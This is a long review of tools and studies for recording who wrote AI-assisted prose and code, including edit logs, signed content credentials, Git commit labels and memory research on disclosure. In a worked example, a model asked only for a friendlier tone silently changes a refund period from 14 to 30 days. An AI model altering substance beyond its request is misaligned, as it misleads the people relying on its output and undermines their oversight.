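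Thirteen published creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary chat panel. AI-written text made up 3.48% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.66% of the others. The writers asked for new content about as often with HaLLMark (6.29 prompts per story) as without it (5.66). With HaLLMark, they seem to have wanted as much material from the model but kept less of it word for word. One writer said HaLLMark's display "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine."

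Rewording AI-generated text removes its highlight, so a writer can lower the measured percentage of AI text while keeping every idea the model supplied. Writers marked a further 2.99% of the text as AI-influenced, but that figure depends on what they noticed and chose to report. Hoque and colleagues cite an Authors Guild guideline that limits AI-generated text to 5% but doesn't explain how to measure it. The average story written with HaLLMark would meet that limit and the average story written with the chat panel would exceed it, but paraphrasing could account for some of the difference.

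The writers were also more comfortable publishing the HaLLMark story under their own names (4.92 against 3.39 on a seven-point scale), but the confidence intervals overlap because there were so few participants.

### Traces for readers

A reader still has to interpret the log. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) shows the history in the document itself, using marks modelled on those left on paper. Masking tape covers text that a model generated, and smudges cover text that it restyled. Eraser crumbs open the prompt, and glue residue shows where the writer inserted a suggestion and later removed it. The system records who or what wrote each stretch of text and, for model text, stores the prompt and the full original output.

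DraftMarks matches text to keystrokes to determine who wrote it. It counts matched text as human and everything else as AI, including anything pasted from another application.

The researchers first showed a prototype to seven teachers, seven academic reviewers and seven general readers. The teachers wanted the most detail, because it showed where a student was struggling. The reviewers wanted the least. One called the tool "extra work" and did not mind AI in the writing, but added, "I care about AI in the idea phase."

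In the main test, 70 people who write or teach for a living read a 600-word essay that someone had written with ChatGPT. Half of them saw the marks, and the other half saw the AI sentences highlighted, with the chat log alongside. The readers with marks correctly answered an average of 4.29 of seven comprehension questions, against 2.86 for the others. On a question about where changes had occurred, 51.4% of the readers with marks were right, against 2.9% of the others. Yet the readers with the chat log felt almost as well informed about the writing process, rating their information 5.24 out of 7, against 5.74 for the readers with marks. Readers may therefore be satisfied with a transcript even when they learn little from it, although the test used only one essay, and even the readers with marks missed more than a third of the questions.

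### A commercial log for classrooms

Grammarly, which makes a widely used writing assistant, announced a logging tool called Authorship in August 2024. Grammarly distinguishes it from AI detection because it tracks text as the user writes in Google Docs or Microsoft Word. The tool labels text as typed, pasted from a web page, or pasted from an unknown source such as a private browsing window. It also labels text that came from AI.

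The company behind Grammarly Authorship advertises reports that show "exactly where every word came from", which is too strong. In *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, Mills, a college writing teacher, reports that the tool correctly labelled text copied from ChatGPT and Claude but marked dictated text as pasted from another source. After criticism in Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025), Grammarly's owner said it would change how reports display text rewritten by its "humanizing" feature and fix the labelling of text from Google's Gemini. There seems to be no published user study of Authorship comparable to those of the research systems, so nobody outside the company can say how often the labels are wrong.

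### Requests attached to the changes they caused

All these tools monitor activity in an editor, so they may miss changes that agents make directly to files. A single prompt to an agent can also cause many unrelated edits. In September 2026, *Who Asked for This?* introduced Reactant, a system that tracks the author's requests instead. The author types an instruction such as "shorten" into the document, beside the passage it concerns. An agent such as Claude Code or Codex carries it out, and Reactant saves the exact request with copies of the document from before and after the change.

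The agent must also submit a list of its edits, stating which words it added, deleted or changed, and what each changed word became. This can't be determined from the two snapshots. If "recieved" becomes "received", the agent may have corrected the word, or deleted it and written a new one that happens to fit. Reactant checks that the listed words are where the agent reported them, and that the listed edits plus the unchanged text reproduce the new version. It labels the list "verified" if it passes, but this means only that the list fits the snapshots. The link between an old word and a new one is still known only from the agent's report. By chaining these links, Reactant can trace a single word back through many revisions.

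Reactant's developer, Chang Xiao, demonstrated it on the introduction to his own paper. The history had 62 saved states: the starting text, 38 results of requests, and 23 changes made outside the system. Clicking "faster" in the phrase "faster editing" opens a request to leave out another paper's name and say how the point "aligns with prior findings". Earlier steps show Xiao asking for that paper as a citation and then correcting which version to cite. A co-author who doubted the claim could see that Xiao had asked for the comparison and that the agent had worded it. Reactant can't distinguish typing from pasting in the 23 outside changes.

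Three of Xiao's colleagues each used Reactant for more than four months and made at least 100 requests. One traced a puzzling passage in a student's paper to an instruction so vague that the agent had also changed a second file. These are examples, and Xiao did not compare Reactant with other tools.

### One sentence in three versions

Suppose the clerk drafts a line for the shop's returns page, and a model rewrites it.

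1. The clerk types, "Broken lamps can be returned within 14 days if you have the receipt."
2. The clerk asks for a friendlier version, and the model writes, "If your lamp arrives broken, simply return it within 30 days with your receipt."
3. The clerk pastes this in and changes "30" back to "14".

Under HaLLMark's rules, 13 of the 14 words in the final sentence (93%) count as AI-written, although the clerk set every term of the policy before the model wrote anything. Labelling the sentence either "AI" or "human" would hide one of their contributions. "Mixed" is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if the model had invented the policy and the clerk had tidied the grammar.

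A lineage keeps the steps apart:

| Words in the final sentence | History |
|---|---|
| within, days, receipt | The clerk's draft, unchanged |
| broken, lamp, return | The model's adaptation of the clerk's "Broken", "lamps" and "returned" |
| with your | The model's replacement for "if you have the" |
| If your, arrives, simply, it | New in the model's version |
| 14 | The clerk's "14", which the model changed to "30" and the clerk changed back |

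The last row is the most informative. The first "14" entered the log before the model proposed anything, so it provides evidence of prior intent that the finished sentence can't. The correction shows that the clerk read at least that part of the rewrite. Since the clerk had asked only for a friendlier tone, the log also shows that the model changed the policy without being asked. Reactant would preserve most of this, but it would save the clerk's typed correction as an outside change, so a reader would have to infer the final link by comparing versions.

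### What the log misses

A log covers only what happens inside the tool. If the clerk reads a sentence in a chatbot on a phone and types it into the editor, DraftMarks counts every word as human. Authorship has a label for an "unnatural typing pattern", according to *Can Google Docs Grammarly Actually Tell What Text Is AI-Generated vs Human-Created?*, a blog post by the marketing agency Brafton. That might catch someone who copies in a steady stream, but probably not someone who pauses and makes a few corrections. Conversely, if a person drafts a paragraph in a notes app and pastes it into a document that DraftMarks is tracking, DraftMarks labels their own work as AI.

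Prompts have the same weakness. Reactant saves a request word for word but doesn't record where the author got it, so the lower bound that Amin and colleagues proved still applies.

A writer can also reject a suggestion and still use its idea, as when the clerk dismisses the model's refund sentence but then promises the same refund in other words. If the tool saved the suggestions it showed, an investigator can see that a ten-day refund was on the screen moments earlier. This is good reason to suspect the idea came from the model, though the clerk might have planned the refund all along. DraftMarks's glue residue helps only if the writer inserted the suggestion before removing it. Siddiqui and colleagues describe an invented student who deletes an AI outline but still follows its structure in the essay.

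Accepting a suggestion takes only a keypress, but the timing can sometimes rule out careful reading, because nobody can weigh up a nine-word promise in a fifth of a second. A thirty-second pause proves much less, since the clerk may have been answering the phone. DraftMarks now lets writers attach reasons to particular edits, but the researchers haven't tested this feature, and a reason added afterwards depends on the writer's memory, as it would without a log.

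### The cost to the writer

Process records expose hesitation and abandoned sentences that writers normally keep to themselves. One participant in the HaLLMark study feared that readers would "nitpick" a fully transparent text, and another did not want to share the summary figures because readers might reduce the work to a single number. Hoque and colleagues also warn that publishers could require such a tool and use it for surveillance.

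Writers have little control over these records when a grade depends on sharing them, although the usual defense of the tools is that the writer stays in control. DraftMarks asks for permission before tracking anything, and Grammarly tells students that they decide when to share a report. But according to St. John's University's *What is Grammarly Authorship LTI in Canvas?*, the version of Grammarly Authorship for the Canvas coursework platform monitors students' writing activity and can submit the report automatically with the assignment.

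Letting writers edit the record protects them better but makes the record weaker evidence, because a reader who knows that the writer could have removed something can't conclude much from its absence. HaLLMark lets writers change its labels and history because its makers meant it to help with honest disclosure, not to enforce rules. Siddiqui and colleagues leave open whether writers should be able to redact DraftMarks's traces.

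Collecting less would also help. Reactant logs no keystrokes and still connects requests with changes. Keystroke logs mainly distinguish typing from pasting, and anyone willing to retype the text can defeat that. An employer who wants to know where a refund promise came from would find most of the available evidence in prompts, suggestions and saved versions. Keystrokes matter more to a student wrongly accused by a detector, because a record of hours of slow typing and revision may be the best defence. That is a reason to let the student keep the log and choose whether to share it.

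### What a signed credential certifies

Someone who receives a log or a label may also want to know that nobody has altered it. *Content Credentials*, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), addresses this with a manifest, a digitally signed set of statements about a file's origin. The manifest records whether the software created the file or opened an existing one, and it can identify a generative model as the source. The signature lets a recipient check who signed the statements and whether anyone has changed them since. With a trusted time-stamp, the manifest can also provide what C2PA calls "proof of existence" at a given time.

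Plain text has no obvious place for a manifest. C2PA's method encodes it as a run of invisible characters that stay with the text when someone copies and pastes it. The manifest includes a hash, a short code computed from the visible text, so changing "ten days" to "fourteen days" makes the check fail. A failed check shows that the text no longer matches the hash, but not who changed it or why. According to *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for one implementation, the standard reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible.

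Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, object that the method breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that defines the characters computers use. The invisible characters are meant to select variant forms of other characters, but C2PA uses them to store data. Constable and Hadley suggest that the EU AI Act's requirement to mark generated text in machine-readable form may have made such a scheme seem urgent.

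Someone can remove the invisible characters without changing the visible text, so a message without a manifest may still have come from a model. A valid manifest can also contain false statements, because the signature guarantees only that the signer made them. If the clerk retypes a chatbot's sentence and the shop's tool signs it as human writing, the customer receives a false statement with a valid signature.

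## Records of who wrote which line of code

Programmers store most source code in a version control system, which keeps the history that plain text has no obvious place for. The most common one, Git, saves a project as a series of commits. A commit is a saved state of the files, with an author, a date, a short message and an identifier that Git computes from the commit's contents and its place in the history. The command git blame shows the last commit that changed each line of a file and that commit's author.

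Git normally takes the author's name from a setting on the developer's computer and does not record who typed the code. An agent may commit its work under that setting or leave its changes for the developer to commit. In both cases, `git blame` shows the developer's name for every line the agent wrote, including lines the developer has never looked at.

In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), programmers said they had trouble telling their own code from an agent's edits even before committing it. One wanted a tool to show which sections were handwritten and which prompts had produced the rest.

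### Labels on whole commits

The simplest remedy is a line at the end of the commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which some agents add automatically. It covers the whole commit, so it can't show which lines of code the agent wrote, and many commits that involved an agent probably don't have one.

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, looked for co-author lines and agent accounts in 1,226 open-source projects. About 6% of the commits from June 2025 to August 2026 carried a sign of one of five agents, usually Claude Code. This is a minimum for these projects, because the count leaves out OpenAI's Codex, which the researchers' rules could not identify, and because users of Claude Code and Cursor can remove the label. The researchers chose projects that had already received at least one contribution from an agent, so the figure is not an estimate for all open-source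 software.

Counts of disclosed AI use also depend on which projects are sampled. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) found that 0.43% of 2026 pull requests (changes submitted for review) disclosed AI use in the median quantum-computing project, compared with 4.56% in the median mainstream scientific Python project. All eight mainstream projects ask for disclosure, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do, so the gap may reflect the rules more than the amount of AI use. In one project, half of the year's commits carried a disclosure, but one maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

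*Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no agent co-author lines in 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course. Where AI use appeared in their projects, the students had described it in prose. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) reports that 29.5% of commits explicitly credited AI, but 95.2% of the commits in its sample mentioned AI in some way, so the 29.5% figure can't be used as a general labelling rate.

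Among open-source projects whose instruction files for coding agents include rules about commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting the AI and 3.5% require it, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026).

A label can also appear without the developer's knowledge. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that Microsoft's VS Code editor added its Copilot assistant as a co-author without permission or notice. One user feared appearing to have used an AI tool their company had not approved. Microsoft has since turned the feature off by default. Horikawa and colleagues note that this default changed in three consecutive releases, so a jump in Copilot labels may only reflect a changed setting.

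Software can't reliably restore missing labels. Horikawa and colleagues removed the labels from commits and trained detectors on what remained. The most precise detector found about half of the agent commits, but only a third of the commits it flagged had been labelled as an agent's. In a set of 1,000 commits with 59 labelled as an agent's, it would flag about 88, including about 29 of the 59. Some of the other flagged commits may also be from agents, because the study counted a commit as human if the researchers found no sign of an agent.

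The detectors also relied more on the commit message than on the code. In the median project, a typical Claude Code message had 73 words and a typical human one had 10. The same detector ranked a random Claude Code commit above a random human one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 60% when the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same project and month.

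### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (January 2026) is a draft standard for recording who or what wrote each line of code. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in agents, but the format is meant to work with any vendor's tools.

The basic unit is a trace record. It lists files, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the line ranges each conversation produced. A contributor entry gives the type (human, AI, mixed or unknown) and can name the model. It can apply to a whole conversation or a single range.

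To find out who wrote a line, a tool uses blame to identify the commit that last changed it, looks up the trace record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line. The record's line numbers are correct only for that commit, since later changes can move code up or down the file. A range can include a content hash, which lets a tool recognise the same lines after they have moved, as long as nobody has edited them.

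A valid record needs only a version number, an ID, a time, and files with line ranges. The commit identifier, the contributor, the hash and the link to the conversation are optional. The format has no standard field for a signature, so a reader can't check who made the record or whether anyone has changed it, as they could with a signed content credential.

Cursor says Agent Trace doesn't try to track legal ownership or copyright, identify the training data behind a model's output, or assess the quality of a contribution. An "AI" label on a line therefore doesn't show who owns the line or whether it works. Agent Trace also doesn't require any particular interface.

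The "mixed" type covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. Like the same label on prose, it therefore doesn't show whose idea the code was.

### Git AI

Agent Trace leaves it to each tool to decide where to store the records and how to keep them correct when the project's history changes. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, has its own format and handles both jobs. It doesn't guess from the style of the code. Supported agents report their edits as they make them, and Git AI keeps track of the lines from there:

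1. Just before an agent edits a file, Git AI saves a checkpoint and attributes any changes since the last checkpoint to the human.
2. Just after the edit, it saves another checkpoint and attributes the new changes to the agent.
3. When the developer commits, it condenses the checkpoints into an authorship log, which lists the lines in each file that came from each agent session.

Git AI attaches the log to the commit as a git note. Git stores notes separately, so adding one doesn't alter the commit or its identifier.

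Under these rules, a change counts as human unless a supported agent reports it. If a developer pastes in a function from a chatbot's website, the next checkpoint attributes it to the developer. The same happens when reporting fails. Git AI's release notes describe updates to Copilot, Codex and Cursor that changed the names of their editing tools and "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI adapted. Some teams also lost attributions under heavy load.

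There seems to be no independent test of how often Git AI's labels are wrong. Git AI's owner also has an interest in the results, because OpenAI, which makes Codex, hired Git AI's founders in September 2026, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026).

Changes to the project's history are the harder technical problem. A rebase moves commits onto a newer version of the project, a squash combines several commits into one, and a cherry-pick copies a commit to another line of development. All three create new commits with new identifiers, but the notes stay attached to the old ones.

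After a rebase, Git AI goes through the new commits in order, matches their lines with the agent's lines in the originals, and writes new logs. For a squash it merges the logs, and for a cherry-pick it copies the attributions of the inserted lines. The documentation lists a few operations that Git AI doesn't fully handle, including Git's command for moving files.

### Twenty lines from an agent

Suppose the lamp shop's developer asks an agent for code that decides whether an order qualifies for a refund. The agent adds 20 lines to an existing file, as lines 101–120. The developer edits lines 105–108, changing the refund period from 30 days to 14. The developer also deletes the last three lines, which would have emailed the customer automatically, and commits the remaining 17.

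Meanwhile, a colleague has added ten lines at the top of the same file. The developer rebases the commit onto the colleague's version, so the refund code moves to lines 111–127.

Another tool, Tracybot (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, *Tracybot*, 2026), handles the four changed lines differently from Git AI. It saves a snapshot before and after each agent edit and compares any block that the developer changes with the agent's version. If the two versions score above 0.75 on a measure of text similarity, Tracybot still attributes the block to the agent.

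| Scheme | Record at the commit | After the rebase |
|---|---|---|
| git blame | The developer, for all 17 lines | The same |
| Co-author line | One label for the whole commit, if anyone added it | The same |
| Agent Trace | AI for 101–104 and 109–117, mixed for 105–108 | The record refers to the old commit, so the tool must update it or search by content hash |
| Git AI | The agent's session for 101–104 and 109–117 | A new note gives 111–114 and 119–127 |
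| Tracybot | The agent for the same 13 lines, and for the other four if they are similar enough | A new note links the new commit to the old snapshots |

The Agent Trace row is based on a tool that writes the record at the commit and uses "mixed" as the specification defines it. According to its documentation, Git AI counts lines that a person edits between agent runs as human, although the summary it prints after a commit also has a "mixed" category.

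Most of these records omit the deleted lines. Cursor's definition of a contribution includes deletions, but a line range can only refer to lines that still exist. Someone could recover the email code from Tracybot's snapshots. That might matter, because deciding not to email customers automatically is as much a decision about the product as anything in the 17 remaining lines.

### What percentage did the AI write?

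The same 20 lines give very different percentages depending on what the developer counts:

| Counting rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Committed lines that blame attributes to an agent | 0/17 | 0% |
| Committed lines that the agent wrote and nobody changed | 13/17 | 76% |
| The same, with each edited line counted as half | 15/17 | 88% |
| Committed lines that began as the agent's, edited or not | 17/17 | 100% |
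| Lines the agent inserted, divided by lines committed | 20/17 | 118% |
| Unchanged agent lines, divided by all the lines the agent wrote | 13/20 | 65% |

The 118% comes from counting inserted lines, a method that real tools encourage. Git AI's founder started the project after finding that the dashboards in Cursor and Claude Code counted this way, and that their totals were far from the number of added lines GitHub showed for him. The 65% measures how much of the agent's work the developer kept.

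The rebase shouldn't change any of these figures. But if the tool loses its notes, a program that treats every unrecorded line as human will report that AI wrote 0% of the lines, and the mistake won't be visible in the code.

In Git AI's sample output, 28 of the 104 added lines are human and 76 are AI, and 47 of the AI lines are marked "accepted". The AI share is 73% if all the AI lines count, but 45% if only the accepted ones do. A person probably edited the other 29 AI lines after the agent wrote them.

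*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) applied such rules to almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. It defines the agent-authored share as the agent's surviving lines divided by all committed lines, which gives 76% in the lamp shop. Its "coding efficiency" divides the surviving lines by all the lines the agent wrote, including those it later replaced itself, while its "code survival rate" leaves those out of the total. If the agent had written and replaced five more lines before the developer stepped in, its efficiency would be 13/25, or 52%, and its survival rate would still be 65%.

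Agents wrote an average of 55.3% of the committed lines in these sessions, but few sessions were close to that average. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and in 25% it wrote none. The sessions come from early users of one logging tool, and about 16% are from that tool's own repository.

Even with full logs, lines can be hard to attribute because one session may contribute to several commits and one commit may draw on several sessions. Baumann and colleagues could link sessions unambiguously to committed lines in only 47.7% of cases, and they restricted their efficiency and survival figures to those cases.

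In a manual check of 100 deletions of agent code, the code was gone in 92 cases, reappeared in the commit with few changes in four, and bore some resemblance to the committed code in another four. A line count would treat all 100 as discarded, so it works fairly well for finding what happened to the agent's text but misses some code that developers rewrote or moved.

None of these rules accounts for what a line does. In the lamp shop, if only unchanged lines count as the agent's, the developer is credited with 24% of the code, but those four lines contain the shop's refund period. Tracybot's similarity score has the same limitation because it measures how much the text changed, not how much the behaviour changed.

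### What the conversation adds

A link from a line of code to the conversation behind it can show what the developer asked for. Cognition (2026), which makes coding agents, argues that developers got used to committing only changed lines because Git dates from 2005, when they emailed changes to one another and bandwidth was limited. Cognition believes context is now scarcer than bandwidth, so each change should be linked to its conversation.

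In the lamp shop, the developer may have asked for "a refund check with our 14-day limit", in which case the agent got the number wrong and the developer corrected it. Or the developer may have asked only for "a refund check", and the agent then proposed a policy, which the developer replaced. The line records are identical in both cases, but the first request shows that the developer already had the 14-day limit in mind. With the second request, the developer may have thought about the limit only after seeing the agent's.

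A link between a line of code and the conversation behind it can cover too much or too little of that conversation to be useful. Albu and colleagues point out that Git AI and Cursor's attribution tool link a line to a whole session, which may include many unrelated tasks. PromptTrace links it to a single prompt, which may be only "go ahead".

Tracybot groups the prompt that changed the code with the planning that led up to it. For Claude Code and Codex, it includes up to five earlier prompts that changed no files, so it could leave out part of a long discussion or include an irrelevant question. It can also turn the conversation into a decision record that lists the options the agent offered and the one the developer chose. The developer has to write the reasons for the choice.

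In a survey of 24 people about Tracybot, 21 gave its grouping at least 4 out of 6 for representing the developer's intent clearly. They judged it from screenshots, and 19 of them had at most two years of professional experience. Participants also found a choice between "human" and "agent" too simple for code that a model wrote and a developer then changed.

Git AI lets a developer ask an agent about a line of code, and the agent can read the conversation in which the line was written. In Git AI's example, someone asks why a program doesn't use a standard library to send its usage data. The agent that can read the conversation answers that a developer had told the earlier agent not to let sending data delay the program's exit. An agent with only the code describes how the files fit together but not why. The first agent's answer is still a model's summary, so a colleague who needs to rely on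 it should read the conversation. That isn't always possible, because for individual users Git AI keeps conversations only on the computer where they took place.

The conversation also can't show where the developer got the idea for the request, and neither can any other record kept inside one tool. It doesn't normally show whether anyone read the resulting code, either. The developer's change to the refund period is good evidence that they read those four lines, but the record would look the same whether they checked each of the other 13 or scrolled past them.

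Baumann and colleagues face this problem in their data. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly all the committed code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both contributed. The agent may have done better work in the first group, or the developers may have checked it less closely.

A reply of "looks good" in the conversation would show only that the developer approved the code. If the refund check later pays a customer twice, the shop can trace the faulty line to a session and a request within minutes, but it would have to ask the developer whether they understood that line.

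## What people remember and report about their own part

When the log doesn't show whose idea something was, the obvious step is to ask the person. Sometimes their memory is the only evidence, as can happen when a model drafts a police report. Schools, journals and employers also rely on memory when they ask people to declare their use of AI after finishing the work. People can answer correctly only if they remember what happened and are willing to report it.

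### How people work out where an idea came from

Source memory is memory of where an idea or text came from, not of its content. Someone can remember a restaurant tip but forget which friend gave it.

In the standard account, which goes back to *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), people infer the source of a memory from its features, because memories don't usually come labeled with their source. Memories of one's own thoughts tend to contain more traces of mental work and fewer sights and sounds than memories of things heard or read, as *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* explains. When these features are weak, people rely on how familiar an idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. They also consider plausibility. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, someone decides that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper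 because the statement fits the paper's politics.

Writing with AI weakens most of these clues. The model's text appears in the writer's own document, on the writer's subject, and it reads easily. Rewriting that text also takes mental work. A week after rewriting the model's sentence about the refund, the lamp shop's clerk may mistake the memory of that work for a memory of having thought of the refund.

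### The AI Memory Gap experiment

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this with 184 adults, most of whom used AI tools several times a week. Each participant entered five ideas, each one to three keywords long, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They had to think of the ideas alone for half of the problems and copy them from a chatbot for the other half. They then expanded each of the 40 ideas into a sentence, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot.

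About a week later they took a memory test, which fewer than one in ten had expected. It contained their 40 sentences and 20 they had never seen, but not the keywords. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the sentence itself.

Participants recognised 87% of their own solutions and correctly rejected 73% of the unseen ones. The table gives the estimated chance that they then named the source correctly.

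| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of naming an idea's source correctly were 95% lower when the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence than when the person did both, and 86% lower in the reverse case. Accuracy itself fell by about 55 percentage points in the first case and 28 in the second. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the 92.4% accuracy of people who did both steps alone corresponds to odds of 92.4/7.6, or about 12.2. A 95% cut leaves odds of about 0.6, which is a chance of 0.6/1.6, or 38%.

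Memory for who wrote the sentence declined less. The odds of remembering correctly were 65% lower when only the idea came from the AI and 63% lower when only the sentence did, a drop of about 12 points in each case.

The 37.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually remembered the idea as their own.

Accuracy partly recovered when the AI did both steps. If the two reductions had simply multiplied, the odds of a correct answer about the idea would have been 12.2 × 0.05 × 0.14, or about 0.085, a chance of only 8%. The estimate was 79.3%. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that a consistent workflow supports memory. But people who had forgotten where an idea came from may instead have inferred it from the sentence in front of them, and 58% mentioned writing style as a clue. Assuming that the idea and the sentence have the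 same source gives the right answer when the AI did both and the wrong one when the work was mixed. This can't be the whole explanation, because that rule alone would have scored only about 20% on ideas in the mixed cases. But if it is part of the explanation, using AI for both steps makes people's guesses correct more than it helps them remember.

A second statistical model separated memory from guessing. When participants recognised a solution, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they guessed, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the sentences.

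Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. When they had put the chatbot's ideas in their own words, they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, and in both kinds of mixed work they were about as sure of their wrong answers about ideas as of their right ones. At the end of the test, they overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative to the number of correct answers, so someone with 40 correct out of 60 would typically have estimated about 45 for ideas and 42 for sentences.

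The experiment counted an idea as the AI's whenever the participant copied it from the chatbot. A participant who typed their own idea into the chat and copied back a tidier version would therefore have been marked wrong for claiming it. Some of the recorded errors may have been accurate accounts of who thought of the idea.

### Would people remember their own writing better?

Someone paid to produce forty quick ideas about other people's problems may care little about them. A writer might remember much better where the argument of their own essay came from. The experiment provides a little support for this, since six participants found the source easier to remember on topics they already knew well. Forty ideas from one sitting also probably blur together more than the contents of a single important letter.

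Older experiments on ideas from other people suggest that caring about the subject isn't enough. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (2012), Perfect and Stark had groups of four students take turns suggesting ideas. Each student then wrote three improvements to some of the group's ideas, pictured others in their mind, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall only the ideas they themselves had suggested.

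One of the two experiments dealt with the students' own course, university facilities, city centre and student life. Of every 12 ideas from other people, students claimed as their own an average of 1.59 that they had improved, compared with 0.66 that they had pictured and 0.62 that they had left alone. It made no difference whether they had improved an idea for their own use or for a student over 65. According to Perfect and Stark, the effect also appeared in an earlier experiment that offered money for avoiding such mistakes. Familiarity doesn't seem to be the cause, since Stark (2005) found in *The Effects of Idea Elaboration on Unconscious Plagiarism* that picturing an idea repeatedly did not make people more likely to claim it.

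So higher stakes don't remove the error, although the students claimed only about one in eight ideas even after improving them. That rate can't be compared with the one in the AI experiment, because the students could leave blanks, while Zindulka and colleagues' participants had to choose a source for every solution they recognised.

Caring about a text could even make people's memory of their own part less accurate, because people revise what they care about. Perfect and Stark report that improving ideas twice led to as many as 13 times the usual number of false claims. But none of these experiments followed people through days of work on their own document, and Zindulka and colleagues call a field study of full writing workflows a necessary next step.

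### Ideas picked up while reading

People also absorb ideas from AI before they start writing, like the clerk who asked a chatbot about angry customers a day before requesting the refund message. *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), a University of Mannheim study, tested whether readers notice this kind of source without prompting. In the study, 101 German speakers imagined preparing for a pub quiz and saw 84 trivia statements, each on a simplified screenshot of one of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. In a surprise test, they were then asked where each statement had appeared, with 42 new statements mixed in.

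Metzger and colleagues used people's mistakes to estimate how often those who recognised a statement but had forgotten which site it came from still remembered whether an AI or a human wrote it. Someone who has forgotten that a statement came from ChatGPT, but remembers that an AI wrote it, will wrongly answer "Gemini" more often than "Wikipedia". The estimate was 0% for AI-written content and 12% for human-written content.

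This supports only the conclusion that people reading facts online don't automatically categorize them as coming from AI or a human, though they might if they had a reason to. Participants hardly remembered the individual sites either, so they may have ignored sources altogether, as Metzger and colleagues acknowledge. They also only read statements, so the result can't be applied to text that people write with a model's help.

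### Whose text it feels like

Researchers often ask whether a text feels like the writer's own. They call this feeling psychological ownership, which *Who Owns the Text?* defines as the sense that something is "mine", independent of legal ownership.

People feel less ownership of their writing when a model supplies text. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which ownership fell more when the AI suggested paragraphs than when it suggested sentences, and more when it wrote than when it edited. As its title indicates, getting people to write longer prompts can restore some of that feeling.

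Writers differ in what they care about owning, so these results may not mean that ownership follows the number of words a person types. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites a finding that academic writers care most about owning the ideas and content, and creative writers about owning the language. An academic could therefore feel that a paper is entirely theirs although a model worded it, while a novelist might feel that a model had taken over a story they had plotted themselves. If a survey asks only "Is this text yours?", some people will answer about the ideas and others about the language.

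### What people disclose

People also leave out help they remember. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, had 30 people publish postcards from an imagined trip to New York. They wrote one themselves and took the others from GPT-3, with different amounts of choice and editing. On average, participants felt the GPT-3 postcards belonged more to the AI than to themselves. But when they filled in a blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI, depending on how they had used it. Draxler and colleagues called this gap the AI ghostwriter effect.

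In a second study, 96 people picked the author from a list that included "AI", and 71 chose an AI label. When the researchers told the same people that a human ghostwriter had produced the text, 79 credited the human. The list probably encouraged disclosure by showing that "AI" was an acceptable answer. It may not explain the whole rise from about a fifth to three quarters, because the second study also used different people and introduced the AI as a ghostwriter.

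Participants had received the text moments before, so forgetting can't explain these omissions. Some compared the AI to Microsoft Word, which nobody credits. Others expected a friend to be offended that they hadn't bothered to write the text themselves.

More recent work suggests that readers and writers disagree most about disclosure when the AI takes the lead. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave each of 727 people a short description of an AI-assisted text, from either the reader's or the writer's side, and asked whether disclosure was necessary. They report that writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of saying yes. For example, if 50% of readers said yes, about 17% of writers would.

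That figure applies when the writer gave the AI little direction. Fang and colleagues' coefficients imply that the odds were less than 5% lower when the writer had steered the AI towards a definite goal, because readers then found disclosure much less necessary and writers found it somewhat more necessary. Writers who let the model choose the content may therefore be the least likely to see a need to mention it, although that is when readers most want to know. Disclosure also seemed more necessary when the writer had used the AI's text almost unchanged, but the writer's effort made no detectable difference. The participants judged invented cases and might act differently with their own work.

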